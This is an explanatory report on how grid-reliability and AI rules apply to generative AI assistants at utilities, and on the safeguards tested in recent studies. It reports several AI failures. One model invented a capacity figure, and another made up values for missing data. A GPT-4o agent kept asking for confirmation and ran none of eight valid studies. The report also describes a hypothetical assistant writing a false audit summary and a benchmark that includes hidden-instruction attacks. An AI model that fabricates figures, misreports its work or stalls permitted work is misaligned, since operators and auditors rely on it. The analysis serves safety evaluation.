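The CIP standards have no separate requirements for generative AI. FERC describes them as results-based, meaning they require an outcome without prescribing a technology. An AI tool therefore has to meet the same requirements as any other software in the same role.

The standards protect BES Cyber Systems, the computers whose failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes, such as an energy management system. They also protect BES Cyber System Information (BCSI), non-public information that someone could use to break into those computers or otherwise threaten them.

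| Information | Can staff give it to an outside model? |
|---|---|
| A published NERC standard or a public tariff | Yes |
| One device name without any context | Usually, because it is not BCSI by itself |
| A control center's network diagram with its addresses | Only if the company has authorised the access and protects the information |
| Engineering details obtained from FERC under a non-disclosure agreement | Only if the agreement allows it |

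Suppose an analyst pastes the network diagram into a public chatbot and asks whether it meets the CIP rules on network boundaries. Even if the answer is correct, the company may have violated CIP-011, which requires it to handle BCSI securely, and CIP-004, which requires it to authorise access in advance.

Small disclosures can also add up. A device name or a network address may be harmless alone, but NERC's definition of BCSI covers collections of addresses. An assistant that stores a year of conversations could hold most of a network map, even if no single question contained anything sensitive.

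The last row of the table covers critical energy infrastructure information, which includes detailed designs and known weaknesses of important facilities. FERC's rules for it date back to a policy statement issued shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to a joint petition published by ISO New England (2026).

These rules do not ban outside suppliers. Under CIP-004-7, a person has access to BCSI only if they can both obtain it and use it. A storage company that holds encrypted files without the key can't use them, so it has no access. That reasoning works less well for an LLM supplier, because the model normally has to process the text unencrypted. Before sending BCSI, the utility needs to know whether the supplier keeps the prompts and which of the supplier's employees could read them.

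### Who has access when software does the reading

The access rules in CIP-004-7 were written for people. Before someone gets electronic access to a high-impact system, or to a medium-impact one that outside networks can reach, the company must train them, check their background and confirm that they need it. When they leave, the company must remove their remote access within 24 hours.

An agent can't pass a background check, and it usually works through a service account, which is a login that belongs to software. Anyone who instructs the agent can use whatever that account can reach. Suppose an engineer has permission to read the security files for one substation, but the agent's account can open the files for all of them. The engineer could ask a general question and receive a passage from a file they aren't allowed to see. If the engineer leaves and the company disables only their personal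 login, a connection they set up for the agent may keep working.

FERC staff addressed this problem in their October 2026 audit report. Its AI lesson concerns access to BES Cyber Systems and BCSI through what FERC calls "super intelligence" tools, including ordinary office products such as ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to Ampyx Cyber, auditors found these tools increasingly embedded in environments that the CIP standards cover. Companies generally controlled the tools but managed their access in different ways. The lesson cites CIP-004-7 requirements R4 on authorising access, R5 on revoking it and R6 on access to BCSI.

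That is mildly reassuring, but the audits covered only several companies and are not public, so the finding doesn't show how many tools had too much access. The finding also creates no new duty. Staff mixed voluntary recommendations with their findings, and the previous year's edition, FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025), includes a notice that the staff's views do not bind the Commission.

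The 2025 audits had already found that some companies used cloud services without ensuring that the services met the standards, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* (2025). Industrial Defender's *FERC’s 2025 Lessons Learned* (2025) quotes a stronger warning that companies with protected systems in the cloud are unlikely to be able to demonstrate compliance. This problem matters most for an agent that can operate equipment. If the agent runs on a supplier's servers and counts as a BES Cyber System, the utility would need evidence about computers that it doesn't own and may not be able to inspect.

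Tom Alrich, who writes a blog on the CIP standards, argues in Energy Central's *Why not let AI operate the power grid?* that none of the CIP requirements apply to an LLM that only advises an authorised person. His reason is that such an LLM has no effect on the grid within 15 minutes.

That is probably right for a chatbot that searches manuals, as long as nobody gives it BCSI. It is less certain for an alarm assistant. NERC's guidance on CIP-002, the standard for rating systems, includes situational awareness among the functions a company should consider. If operators rely on the assistant's summary instead of the raw alarms, one that leaves out an overload could affect the grid well within 15 minutes. A company that wants to call such a tool advisory should be able to show that its operators can work without it.

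### When the vendor changes the model

CIP-010-4 requires companies to record a baseline of each protected system's operating system or firmware, installed software, open network ports and security patches. It also requires staff to authorise any change to these items and check beforehand which security controls the change could affect.

An assistant's advice can change while every item in the baseline stays the same. Suppose a utility approves an alarm assistant that runs on the vendor's servers. The vendor later replaces the LLM with a newer one, which writes shorter summaries and leaves out alarms it treats as minor. The utility's screen, software version and network ports are unchanged, so nobody opens a change request. The utility may first learn of the update when an operator asks why an alarm was missing.

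Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* gives other examples, such as a vendor turning on a new feature in a product that the utility approved two years earlier. In a later article, Ampyx Cyber lists changes that should reopen an approval, including a new model version, a connection to new data, wider permissions and the removal of a human approval step. A change in permissions is especially important because it can turn a read-only tool into one that acts.

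Ampyx Cyber sells advice on these standards, which gives it a reason to look for gaps, but this gap follows directly from what the baseline contains. The gap is smaller for a utility that runs an open-weight model on its own servers, because the utility has to install the files for any new model itself. Many compliance chatbots fall outside CIP-010 altogether because they are not part of a protected system. For those, the utility has only its own policies and its contract with the vendor.

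### "The AI told us to" is no defence

FERC's clearest guidance on responsibility for AI concerns energy trading. Its enforcement office published it on 19 November 2026 in an annual report, which the law firm Baker Botts summarises in *For The First Time, FERC Provides Compliance Guidance* (2026). Market rules still apply to a company that trades with AI, and relying on AI is no defence to a charge of market manipulation. Even if the software selected the trades, FERC will attribute them to the company and possibly to individual traders.

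Manipulation requires scienter, meaning the company acted knowingly or recklessly. Software has no intent in the legal sense, so a trader might argue that nobody intended the scheme. FERC therefore examines how people trained and supervised the AI, so it advises companies to keep the prompts and instructions they used to train it. Baker Botts adds that these may count as trade data, which some sellers must keep for five years. FERC also recommends testing AI-generated strategies on past market data and auditing them regularly.

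The guidance does not cover reliability standards. Crowell & Moring's *What 2025 Enforcement Actions Show About FERC's Priorities* notes that the same office investigates violations of those standards, which raises the question of how far the guidance's reasoning applies to them.

The existing rules on responsibility carry over easily to assistants. A transmission operator that misses a Real-time Assessment violates R13 of TOP-001-6 even if the assistant gave it the wrong interval, because NERC doesn't have to prove intent. NERC can't penalise the assistant's supplier, because the standards apply to users, owners and operators of the bulk power system. A utility would have to recover its losses under its contract with the supplier, and software contracts often limit what the supplier must pay.

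The advice on prompts applies less directly. No reliability standard appears to require companies to keep their conversations with an assistant, and the evidence for R13 covers only a rolling 30 days. Saved prompts would still help a company show when an error began and whether anyone checked the answer. If they contain BCSI, the company also has to protect the archive.

One part of the trading guidance applies directly to companies that own both power lines and a trading business. FERC's Standards of Conduct forbid a transmission provider to favour its own marketing affiliate, and FERC warns that a company using AI could break them by accident. For example, if one assistant serves the whole company, a trader might ask it why prices could rise next week. The assistant might then mention a line outage from a control-room file that competitors can't see, even though neither the trader nor the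 control room intended to share the information.

### What an error can cost

The Federal Power Act allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. FERC adjusts that maximum for inflation and set it at $1,584,648 in January 2025.

Suppose an assistant drafts a procedure that sets the interval for Real-time Assessments at 60 minutes instead of 30, and every shift follows it for 120 days. The company misses half of the required assessments, which is easily enough for a "Severe" violation of a "High"-risk requirement. The theoretical maximum penalty for this one violation is 120 days × $1,584,648 per day, or about $190 million.

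A company is unlikely to be fined that much for a wrong number in a procedure. The Act requires a penalty to be reasonably related to the seriousness of the violation and to take account of timely efforts to fix it. In 2019, one of NERC's best-known security settlements was $10 million for 127 violations, an average of about $79,000 each. The three TOP-001 settlements mentioned earlier totalled $185,000.

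Within the maximum, NERC's sanction guidelines adjust the starting penalty for how the company behaved. Duration matters because a continuing violation can count for each day, although some requirements, such as a quarterly review, can only be missed once per period. The same 120-day error could therefore end in several ways:

- An analyst finds it, and the company corrects the procedure, reports itself and searches for similar errors. The guidelines give credit for self-reporting, cooperation and prompt correction.
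- An auditor finds it first. The company can still get credit for cooperating, but not for reporting a violation it had not noticed.
- A manager finds it and deletes the assistant's records before the audit. The guidelines treat concealment as a reason to increase the penalty substantially.

A silent rule violation makes the first outcome unlikely and keeps adding days.

An assistant could create a harder case by writing false evidence. Suppose it summarises the logs for an audit and writes that all assessments took place, when half are missing. If the staff believe the summary, submitting it is careless but probably not concealment, because concealment implies an intent to hide the violation. If they discover the mistake and leave the summary in the file, their conduct is much harder to defend. The company should keep the logs behind the summary, because they may be the only way to show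 what its staff knew.

### Advice for control rooms that nobody can enforce

NERC published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations in November 2024. It presents these tools as support for system operators, who still make the final decisions, and discusses risks such as poor data and weak security. Like any NERC white paper, it creates no duties, so an auditor can't cite a company for ignoring it.

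In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partners including Australia, the United Kingdom, Canada and Germany published more specific guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies want operators to understand the risks of AI, have a clear reason for using it, set up governance and testing, maintain human oversight, and ensure it can fail safely.

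They also advise against using LLMs to make safety decisions in these environments. They favour sending selected measurements out of the control network to the AI over giving it a permanent path in. A system like eGridGPT could work that way, because it needs live data but leaves the action to the operator. An agent that adjusts generators by itself could not, because its commands have to get back into the control network. The guidance is voluntary, but a utility that ignored it could find its choices hard to explain after an accident.

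### States start by asking where the tools are

State regulators oversee utilities' local networks and retail service, including many systems that NERC's standards don't cover. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to report twice a year on their use of AI, with the first reports due 60 days later, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). The reports will separate machine learning from generative AI, and the commission will use them to decide what further rules it needs. Its concerns include misconfigured models and fabricated information.

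Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, calls New York's review an audit of gas, water and electric utilities. For now it is closer to an inventory, since the utilities describe their own tools. An inventory is still useful, because a regulator can't tell whether 50 plants got their settings from the same assistant unless it knows which plants use that assistant.

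New York also has unusual freedom to act on what it learns. The Federal Power Act lets states regulate reliability if their rules don't conflict with NERC's standards. It gives New York alone an explicit right to set rules that produce greater reliability within the state, as long as they don't reduce it elsewhere.

Connecticut may follow. In October, its attorney general and consumer counsel petitioned the state's utility regulator for a review that would list each AI system, its level of human oversight and the rules for its use, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). They also want details about outside vendors. Keller (2026) reports in *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use* that the petition relies on statements by Avangrid and Eversource that they were adopting AI tools.

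Arizona's docket starts with the benefits of AI. In *Marquez Peterson puts hot potato in ACC's lap*, Rappaport writes that Lea Marquez Peterson, a member of the Arizona Corporation Commission, wants AI to help utilities with grid efficiency, storm response and maintenance. Rappaport, a hostile columnist, predicts that utilities will resist because they earn a return of about 10% on new equipment and nothing on avoiding it. That incentive is real for software that replaces construction, but it gives a utility little reason to resist an assistant that cuts paperwork.

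### Is an adviser a safety component in Europe?

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. One category covers AI systems intended as safety components in managing and operating certain infrastructure, including the supply of electricity. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July postponed them for this category to 2 December 2027.

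The Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. For infrastructure, its introductory text narrows this to systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. It gives systems for monitoring water pressure as an example. Tools used only for cybersecurity don't count.

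| Assistant | Probably a safety component? |
|---|---|
| Answers questions about grid codes | No |
| Suggests the cheapest generator schedule | Probably not, if separate software enforces the limits |
| Suggests how to relieve an overload | Unclear |
| Decides which alarms the operator sees first | Quite possibly |
| Disconnects equipment to prevent damage | Yes |

A tool can have a protective role even if a person has to act on its advice. A pressure monitor, for example, often works by warning someone. A vendor therefore can't settle whether a tool counts as protective by calling it advisory. It matters more whether the tool is meant to protect people or equipment, and what happens when it fails. By those criteria, an alarm assistant has a more protective role than a scheduling tool, even though both only display text.

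The Act also has an exception for listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they do a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a person to assess. A tool that sorts trip reports for an engineer might qualify, but one that recommends a switching action during an emergency would be less likely to, because it is meant to influence the decision.

The supplier first sets the system's intended purpose, but the utility can change it. If a control room starts using a general chatbot to protect the grid, the utility could take on the duties of a high-risk system's provider. A utility that uses a high-risk system as intended has lighter duties, such as assigning trained people to oversee it and keeping its logs for at least six months. Providers must design the system for that oversight, and the Act specifically mentions automation bias. Providers must also report serious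 incidents, including a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. NERC's standards contain no comparable duty to report an AI system's part in an outage.

### Do AI tools need rules of their own?

Schlottmann, who works for a compliance contractor, thinks utilities can manage with the rules they have. He recommends putting AI tools through the same review as other tools that affect reliability or protected information, and he describes his list of evidence as good practice, not "a separate AI standard". FERC likewise applied the existing market rules to trading.

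The time it takes to write a standard is also a practical argument for this. NERC's project to adapt the CIP standards to virtualization, which lets one physical computer do the work of several, began in 2016. FERC approved the 11 resulting standards in March 2026. According to T&D World, they give companies more flexibility to adopt modern tools, but the technology was already common when the work started. An AI standard that described today's assistants and took ten years would be out of date by the time it was approved.

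Some existing rules also apply more broadly than their wording suggests. TOP-010-1(i), an operating standard, requires transmission operators to have a process for checking the quality of the analysis in their Real-time Assessments. That process would presumably cover an assistant that contributed to the analysis. The standard also requires a monitor that alerts operators when their alarm software has failed, which FirstEnergy lacked in 2003.

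By contrast, Dennis DiBari of New York's Department of Public Service told the commission that a possible AI failure in critical infrastructure "represents a new risk category", WXXI News reports. Alrich describes a discussion among grid security specialists about how to expand the CIP standards so that companies can use AI with protected systems. He opposes this, arguing that CIP-004 should never treat an AI agent like a person who has passed a background check, because nobody can fully audit an LLM or be sure they have fixed a fault in it.

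His standard is "100% certainty" that an agent would never invent an emergency and disconnect a line, which no human operator could meet either. But his narrower point about access is sound, because a background check can't show how software will behave. His view that only a very naive person would blindly follow an LLM's advice is less convincing, because the medical trials described earlier found that trained professionals often followed wrong suggestions.

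The strongest case for a new rule is that no NERC standard requires a general test of an assistant's advice before a system operator can rely on it, even though the operator has to pass an examination before working at the desk. CIP-004 controls who can use the tool, and CIP-010 controls some changes to it. A utility could comply with both and still have an assistant that confuses a normal line rating with an emergency one. The operating standards would make the utility responsible for the resulting violation, but only after it happened.

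NERC could close that gap without writing a standard for every chatbot. It could require companies to list the AI tools that influence real-time decisions, protection settings or operating procedures, and to test them before use and again whenever the model or its data sources change. The rule would not have to mention LLMs, so it would not become outdated when a new kind of model is introduced. Whether it covers a tool should depend on how people use the tool's answers, not on how close the tool is to the control room.

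## Which safeguards work, and what do they miss?

No NERC standard requires a utility to test an assistant's advice, so utilities and their suppliers choose the safeguards themselves. The best results so far come from ordinary software that blocks an LLM's action or supplies a number so the LLM doesn't have to. Safeguards are weaker when the LLM misreads a rule, because software can recalculate a power flow but can't reliably interpret a legal duty.

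### The right version of the right document

In a version-controlled library, every standard has labels for its version, jurisdiction, effective dates and the types of company it binds. Software uses these labels to select the applicable standards before passing any text to the LLM. A US analyst who asked about TOP-003 in October 2026 would get TOP-003-7, while an analyst in Ontario would get TOP-003-6.1. The library must also keep old versions, because an auditor next year will ask whether the company followed the rule that applied this year.

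Software can also check citations. If the assistant must quote the requirement it relies on, a program can compare the quotation with the stored text and reject the answer if they differ. This catches invented requirements and altered wording. It doesn't catch a real quotation that fails to support the claim, such as citing R13 for a duty to run assessments in-house, or an exception that the search missed. A wrong label does more damage. If someone enters Ontario's date for the US version, every US analyst gets the old text for three months, and the check passes because the quotations match the stored text.

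The evidence for this safeguard is indirect. GridCodex gave better answers when its search improved, but it was tested on other countries' grid codes, not NERC's standards. EPRI Journal advises utilities to test the search separately from the LLM, because an average gain can hide cases in which irrelevant sources made the answer worse.

### A control-room assistant behind fixed rules

Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, tested a stricter design for control rooms. They connected an LLM to a simulation of the Greek high-voltage grid and put a layer of ordinary software between the two. The LLM can produce only a request for a tool or a final answer, and the layer enforces four rules:

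- Only nine approved tools can run.
- The agent gets a fixed number of steps per question, normally five.
- Three of the tools run only after the operator approves that exact request.
- Every number in the results comes from the simulator, the database or the request itself.

To enforce the last rule, the layer gives each result a label such as F1. The LLM writes the label in its answer, and the layer replaces the label with the result's value, unit and time. If the LLM writes a number itself, the layer discards the LLM's text and shows a standard summary.

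The benchmark has 118 tasks, including 14 attacks, such as an instruction hidden in an equipment description. Mylonas and colleagues ran every task three times with the layer and three times without it, using the same LLM.

| Result | With the layer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that ran without the required approval | 0 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| Runs that exceeded the step limit | 0 of 354 | 8 of 354 |
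| Answers whose numbers all had a source | 199 of 199 | 107 of 273 |
| Ordinary tasks completed correctly | 172 of 186 | 88 of 186 |

The rules also held in all 1,416 runs with four LLMs. The checks took 12 to 16 milliseconds per request, compared with about two seconds for the LLM.

The 45 actions in the first row were less serious than they sound. They were simulations and forecasts, most of which the user had asked for, and none could operate real equipment. The software ran them because there was no approval step. Still, the test shows that an approval step in ordinary code works no matter what the LLM writes.

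The approval layer can't ensure that an approved request is correct. In a longer test of 590 runs, 3 of 60 ordinary proposals covered only one line when the user had asked for two. The layer held these proposals for approval, as designed, but could not alert the operator to the missing line.

Wrong data can also get through. In 11 of 310 ordinary runs (3.5%), the LLM chose the wrong source or setting. For example, it fetched forecast generation instead of forecast demand, or data for the hour next to the one requested. The layer let these answers pass because every number in them had a source. Mylonas and colleagues call each mistake "a checkable event rather than a silent one", because the answer includes its source and settings. Operators would have to read those details to catch the mistake, and no operators took part in the study. The researchers plan to test whether operators catch such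 errors in a control-room simulation.

The researchers also replaced the LLM with a simple program that matches words in the question to tools. It followed every rule and completed 144 of the 186 ordinary tasks. It could not complete the 36 runs that needed two tools in a row, but it got 96% of the rest right, compared with 94% for the LLM in the longer test. The benchmark builds its questions from templates, which helps a word-matching program, and real operators would phrase their questions more freely. Still, a utility whose operators mostly ask routine questions should try the simple program first.

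### Refusing to answer

An assistant should refuse to answer when it has no source. For measurements, software can enforce this by counting the readings. The Greek system compares the number of readings in the requested period with the number it expects, and returns an error if fewer than half are there. Without the layer that makes this check, the same LLM made up values in all 30 runs with missing data. But the cut-off is lenient. If an operator asks for a day's maximum and 60% of the readings are present, the system returns a value with at most a warning about data quality, although the real peak may be in the missing 40%.

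Failed lookups are harder to detect when the source is a set of documents, because a search nearly always returns some passage, even if the right one is missing. A person or a program has to judge whether the passage supports the answer, and an LLM can get that wrong too.

Safeguards can stop an assistant from carrying out valid requests. *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes an agent that studies whether a new power plant or large customer can connect to the grid. At first, the agent handled only 2 of 15 incomplete requests correctly, often because it went ahead with assumed values. A fixed check that asks for missing details raised this to 15 of 15. But the agent also asked for details it didn't need, and it handled only 5 of 8 complete requests to connect a new customer correctly. With GPT-4o as its LLM, it kept asking for confirmation and ran none of those eight studies.

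### When a trusted solver answers a different question

A simulator removes the LLM's arithmetic errors only if the LLM uses it. DeepSeek-R1, one of the LLMs in Grid-Mind, skipped the calculation and reported that a bus on the 118-bus test grid could take about 127 MW of new load, whereas the calculation gives 3.9 MW.

Shamseldein responded with three defences against invented figures. The instructions tell the LLM not to invent them, which helps only if it follows them. A program recognises questions about capacity and sends them straight to the calculation. A second program scans each answer for figures such as "50 MW" and adds a warning if the agent ran no analysis for that reply. The scan would miss an invented limit for one bus if the agent had calculated the limit for another in the same reply. In a test of the two programs, neither of two LLMs invented a number in eight capacity questions,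 whether the programs were on or off, so the test can't show that the programs help.

Even a correct solver applies only the criteria that its designer chose. By default, a project fails Grid-Mind's N-1 check only if it causes new violations. If the loss of one line already overloads its neighbour by 15%, and the project would raise this to 25%, the project still passes unless the user has turned on a stricter setting. That default suits a study of who caused a problem, but an operator could reasonably take "N-1 passed" to mean that the grid was secure.

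Fixed rules can also contradict one another. Akhtar, Rafy and Srivastava (2026), in *Large Language Model Assisted Operational Monitoring for Battery Energy Storage System*, built a monitor in which an LLM writes database queries and fixed rules assess the results. When they asked about voltage violations, the monitor labelled the worst location "vulnerable". When they asked whether the violations coincided with excess reactive power, it reported the same 621 events and the same voltage drop at that location, but labelled the overall condition "stable". The second rule did not classify the drop as severe. An operator who asked only the second question would have seen only the "stable" label.

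### Can guardrails "eliminate hallucinations"?

Separating the LLM from live data and controls limits the damage if it makes a mistake or an attacker manipulates it. The separation works best when it is enforced by permissions that the LLM cannot change. Akhtar and colleagues filtered the LLM's queries before they reached the database. The filter passed all 20 ordinary queries, 19 of which fetched the intended data, but it rejected only seven of ten unsafe or unsupported requests. A read-only database account would block any attempt to change data, even if the filter missed it.

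EPRI's alarm assistant, aLLarMa, also relies on separation. An operator asks in plain English about alarms and gets a network diagram, a table and an explanation from the LLM. The tool can run on a utility's own server or a laptop without an internet connection, which helps keep protected information inside the company. In slides for a March webinar, EPRI (2026) claims that operational data is "securely segregated from the LLM" and that "by-design guardrails eliminate hallucinations".

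The claim is plausible for the table if its alarms come straight from the database. But the LLM could still request the wrong substation or hour, or explain a correct table wrongly. This year EPRI also added "basic suggested actions", which can be wrong even if every alarm they are based on is real. The Greek system also takes its numbers from a database, and it still fetched the wrong ones in 3.5% of ordinary runs.

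EPRI's slides give no error rate. *aLLarMa*, by Shah, Kelly and Tang, is more useful because it offers a benchmark dashboard that links every figure to the raw test log, so outsiders can check it. Even an excellent score would not justify the word "eliminate". If the tool misreported one alarm in 1,000, it would make about one mistake on an average day in Texas and about 100 on a day like those of the February 2021 storm.

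### Adding formal reasoning

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services are trying to build knowledge of physics into the AI. They plan to use neuro-symbolic AI, which combines an LLM's pattern recognition with explicit knowledge and step-by-step reasoning, according to AZoM, and to test it in the laboratory's grid operations centre. The system could help operators decide where to shut off power during wildfires or how to keep it flowing during a hurricane. No results have been published yet.

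In principle, the same approach could help with legal rules. For the solar plant that opens in three phases, a program could store the registration rule, add up the phases and return January 2027 every time. It would still fail if an engineer had entered the completion of the whole plant as the trigger, or if the LLM had copied a wrong date from the project file. Formal reasoning can guarantee that a conclusion follows from the stored rules and facts, but somebody has to make sure those are right.

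The laboratory has already built a simpler tool, described in *GridCoPilot for Thermal Events* (Chaturvedi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026). An LLM turns questions about heatwaves and cold spells into database queries, and ordinary code displays the results. Analysts can read the query to check whether it covers the right region and dates, though this is less useful to someone who can't read queries.

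### Logs and trial runs

A log can help trace an error to its source, though it cannot prevent one. To reconstruct an answer, an auditor needs the question, the model version and its instructions, the passages or grid data the model received, each tool's result and the name of whoever approved the action. The Greek system records the settings and result of every tool request, including blocked ones. Mylonas and colleagues used these records to trace each of the 11 wrong answers to a particular choice by the LLM.

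Logs for newer assistants need to record more. EPRI's Raphson, which runs grid studies for engineers, stores what worked in earlier projects and reuses it, so the same question could get a different answer next month even if the LLM and the documents stay the same. EPRI lists decision auditing as a core objective for Raphson, and the record would have to include what was in memory when Raphson gave the answer. Logs also don't cover what happens outside the assistant, so if an engineer copies a relay setting into a spreadsheet, nobody can trace it back unless the source is noted there.

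A trial run can reveal an assistant's errors before anyone acts on them. The assistant receives real questions while staff work as usual without seeing its answers. Engineers later compare those answers with what the staff did. POWER magazine's *Empowering the Grid* suggests piloting AI on a digital twin with no physical connection to the grid.

Trial running measures the assistant's accuracy on the utility's own questions, which no public benchmark can do. It can't measure automation bias, because staff don't see its advice. It also treats the staff's answers as correct, so if the same outdated procedure misleads both the staff and the assistant, their shared error counts as a success. Engineers should therefore check a random sample of the cases where they agree.

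### What a test without errors proves

If an assistant's true error rate is *p*, the chance that it answers *n* independent questions without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

| Questions answered without an error | Error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 118 | 2.5% |
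| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,416 | 0.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One error in 300 would raise the bound from 1.0% to about 1.6%. The first row matches Shamseldein's test of the defences against invented numbers, so even a very unreliable tool could have given the eight clean answers he got from each LLM.

The bounds hold only if the questions are independent and representative of real use. Mylonas and colleagues calculate from 1,416 runs that their rules hold in at least 99.8% of cases, but warn that repeats of related tasks are not independent. Only 87 of the 118 questions have different wording. If the repeats added no information, the failure rate could still be as high as 3.4% after 87 clean results. Besides counting runs, engineers can inspect rules written in ordinary code. Mylonas and colleagues suggest formally verifying the layer as a next step.

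Emergencies are the hardest cases to sample. Suppose one question in 1,000 comes during an emergency. A representative test of 3,000 questions would contain about three emergency questions. An assistant that got half of all emergency questions wrong would have a one in eight chance of answering all three correctly. If it made no other mistakes, its overall error rate would be 0.05%, so it would meet a 0.1% target despite being too unreliable to use in an emergency.

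Testing emergencies separately would again take 300 of them for a 1% bound. North America had 25 declared energy shortages in 2023. At that rate, collecting 300 would take 12 years, and the grid and the LLM would have changed long before then. Utilities therefore have to simulate most emergencies, and a simulation includes only the problems that its designers thought of. Before the 2011 San Diego blackout, planners' studies left out the effects of protection systems, so a test built on those studies would have left them out too.

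### Starting again after every change

A model's clean record doesn't carry over to a new version, so the utility has to test again when the vendor changes the model. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) warns that frequent updates may make it difficult to meet the change-management requirements in the CIP standards.

The time a test takes depends on whether a program or a person marks the answers. At about two seconds each, the Greek system could answer 3,000 questions in under two hours, and a program could score nearly all of them. If a compliance analyst had to spend 15 minutes on each answer, the marking would take 750 hours, or more than four months of full-time work. If the vendor updated its model every quarter, a new version would arrive before the analyst had finished marking the previous one.

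A smaller test is more practical but can miss a gradual decline. In the Greek study, overall success ranged from 89.8% to 94.1% across the four LLMs. In a single pass through 118 tasks, that gap is five tasks, which could easily be due to chance. A small test will still catch a model that suddenly fails at a whole type of question.

An assistant's answers can change even when the underlying model stays the same. When Mylonas and colleagues raised an LLM's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks its words, from 0 to 0.7, the share of runs in which it used the right tool correctly fell from 96.8% to 91.9%. New instructions or documents can also change the answers. Because a vendor's update can bypass the utility's change process, the utility could ask the assistant the same few dozen questions every day and investigate when the answers change.

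### Checks that share a mistake

Safeguards work well together when they catch different errors. Two independent checks that each miss 20% of errors would together cut a 5% error rate to 0.2%.

Now suppose a fifth of the wrong answers, or 1% of all answers, come from an outdated document that both checks also use, so neither check can catch them. The share of all answers that are wrong and get through becomes 1% + (4% × 0.2 × 0.2) = 1.16%, almost six times as high. A third check based on the same document would lower it only to 1.03%, while replacing the document would reduce it far more.

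Grid models create the same problem. The Greek system measures the total load on the grid, then divides it equally among the 20 load points in its model. Real demand is not spread evenly, so the calculated flows can be wrong even when the solver works perfectly. The system's developers also used simulations of the same network to train a machine-learning tool that predicts whether the grid will satisfy the N-1 rule. If that network model has a wrong line rating, the solver and the predictor may both classify an unsafe plan as secure, and their matching results would give an operator little reason to check further.

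A useful second check needs a different source of information. Comparing calculated flows with meter readings would expose the unrealistic load pattern or a switch in the wrong position, but not a wrong rating, because meters measure how much power a line carries, not how much it can safely carry. To catch a wrong rating, an engineer has to check the equipment records or inspect the line. Similarly, checking a legal duty means reading the current standard on NERC's website instead of the copy in the company's library.

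### SAFERai.power

Utilities currently have to assemble this evidence themselves, though some guidance exists. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026) takes grid operators through five steps, ending with the choice of safeguards according to the consequences of a failure. In August, EPRI (2026) launched a larger effort, SAFERai.power, to develop a common way to judge whether an AI system is ready for use. SAFER stands for safety, accountability, fairness, explainability and reliability.

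The initiative plans to produce a risk framework, evidence packages and an open-source toolkit for carrying out assessments. The framework will describe ways AI can fail and sort uses by consequence and by how much the AI can do without a person. The evidence packages will contain templates, including an "AI System Risk File" that covers a system's purpose, data, limits, test results, incidents and the changes that should trigger a new assessment.

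The most useful idea is to separate the supplier's evidence that a product is safe from the utility's. EPRI's *SAFERai.power* points out that a product can be sound in principle and still be unsafe in a particular utility because of its permissions, connections or staff training. A supplier's test on a clean document library would not show what happens when a utility adds ten years of old procedures.

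Most of the 28 founding members that T&D World lists are utilities. The others include NERC, the grid operators PJM and MISO, and technology companies such as Microsoft and NVIDIA. EPRI says that regulators are represented, but the list includes neither FERC nor any state commission. Members pay between $15,000 and $40,000 a year for two years and contribute about 80 hours of expert time. EPRI says larger fees do not buy more influence.

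EPRI has so far published an outline and a timetable, but not the framework or the toolkit. Version 1.0 is due in months 13 to 18, and the full toolkit in 2028. If the months are counted from the August announcement, version 1.0 will arrive between August 2027 and January 2028. The toolkit will use an LLM to help collect information and draft documents, although people will keep authority over important decisions. Reviewers will have to check those drafts against the original test results, or an LLM's mistake could end up in the file meant to show the assistant is safe.
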